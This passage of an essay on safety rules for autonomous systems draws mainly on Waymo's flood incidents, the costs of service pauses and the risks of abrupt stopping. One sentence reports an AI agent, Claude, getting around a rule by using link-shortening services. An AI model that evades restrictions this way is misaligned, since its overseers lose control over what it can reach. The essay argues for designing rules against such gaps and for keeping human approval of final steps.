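Waymo's experience with floods shows how a rule can fail soon after a company introduces it. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The detection was a usable warning, but the software responded too weakly. The flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

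Waymo added a fixed limit the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. A month later, a sudden storm in Atlanta left another unoccupied car stuck in floodwater. The limit covered flooding, but the information needed to apply it arrived too late. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect.

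A burst water main would expose a different gap, because it can flood a road in dry weather. Waymo did not answer when AJC (2026), Atlanta's main newspaper, asked how its cars would respond to such a flood. Adding burst pipes to the list would help with that case, but there will always be others, so the car itself still has to recognise deep water reliably and stop.

Agents may also look for a way around a rule, as Claude did when it used link-shortening services, whereas a car does not search for gaps in its map boundary. A rule for a capable agent therefore has to restrict what the agent can reach by any method, because a list of forbidden methods will probably leave some out.

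#### Useful work that rules prevent

Broad limits also stop much work that would have gone well. AJC (2026) reported the return of Waymo's Atlanta service after a week's closure. By then, its San Antonio service had been closed for about a month. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo also paused service in four Texas cities because severe weather was forecast. Nobody can say how many cars would otherwise have driven into floodwater, so nobody can calculate whether those pauses were worthwhile.

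A pause can increase the total harm if people switch to something more dangerous. Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, some passengers who switched to human drivers because of the suspension face a higher risk. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, including many on city streets, and is weak evidence about construction zones, where its cars had a known fault. The argument is therefore much stronger against closing an entire service than against keeping cars out of construction zones.

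#### When stopping is the dangerous choice

All of these safeguards depend on the system having somewhere safe to stop. During the Atlanta storm, a Waymo car carrying an AJC videographer tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. A remote worker had to reverse it out. The car then drove into water twice more, and the journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

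Losing control abruptly can be worse than continuing. In Seegert and colleagues' tests, the connection between the software and the vehicle failed twice while the car was steering, and the car nearly hit the edge of the road. In another case the connection failed at a traffic light, and the software could not drive on without a complete restart. A car stopped at a red light becomes an obstacle if it can't move when the light turns green.

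Software agents can also stop at a bad moment. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave both the old and new databases incomplete. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the agent work on a copy and switch to it only when the whole job has passed its checks. The agent can then stop at any point before the switch without damaging the original, and a person needs to approve only the switch.
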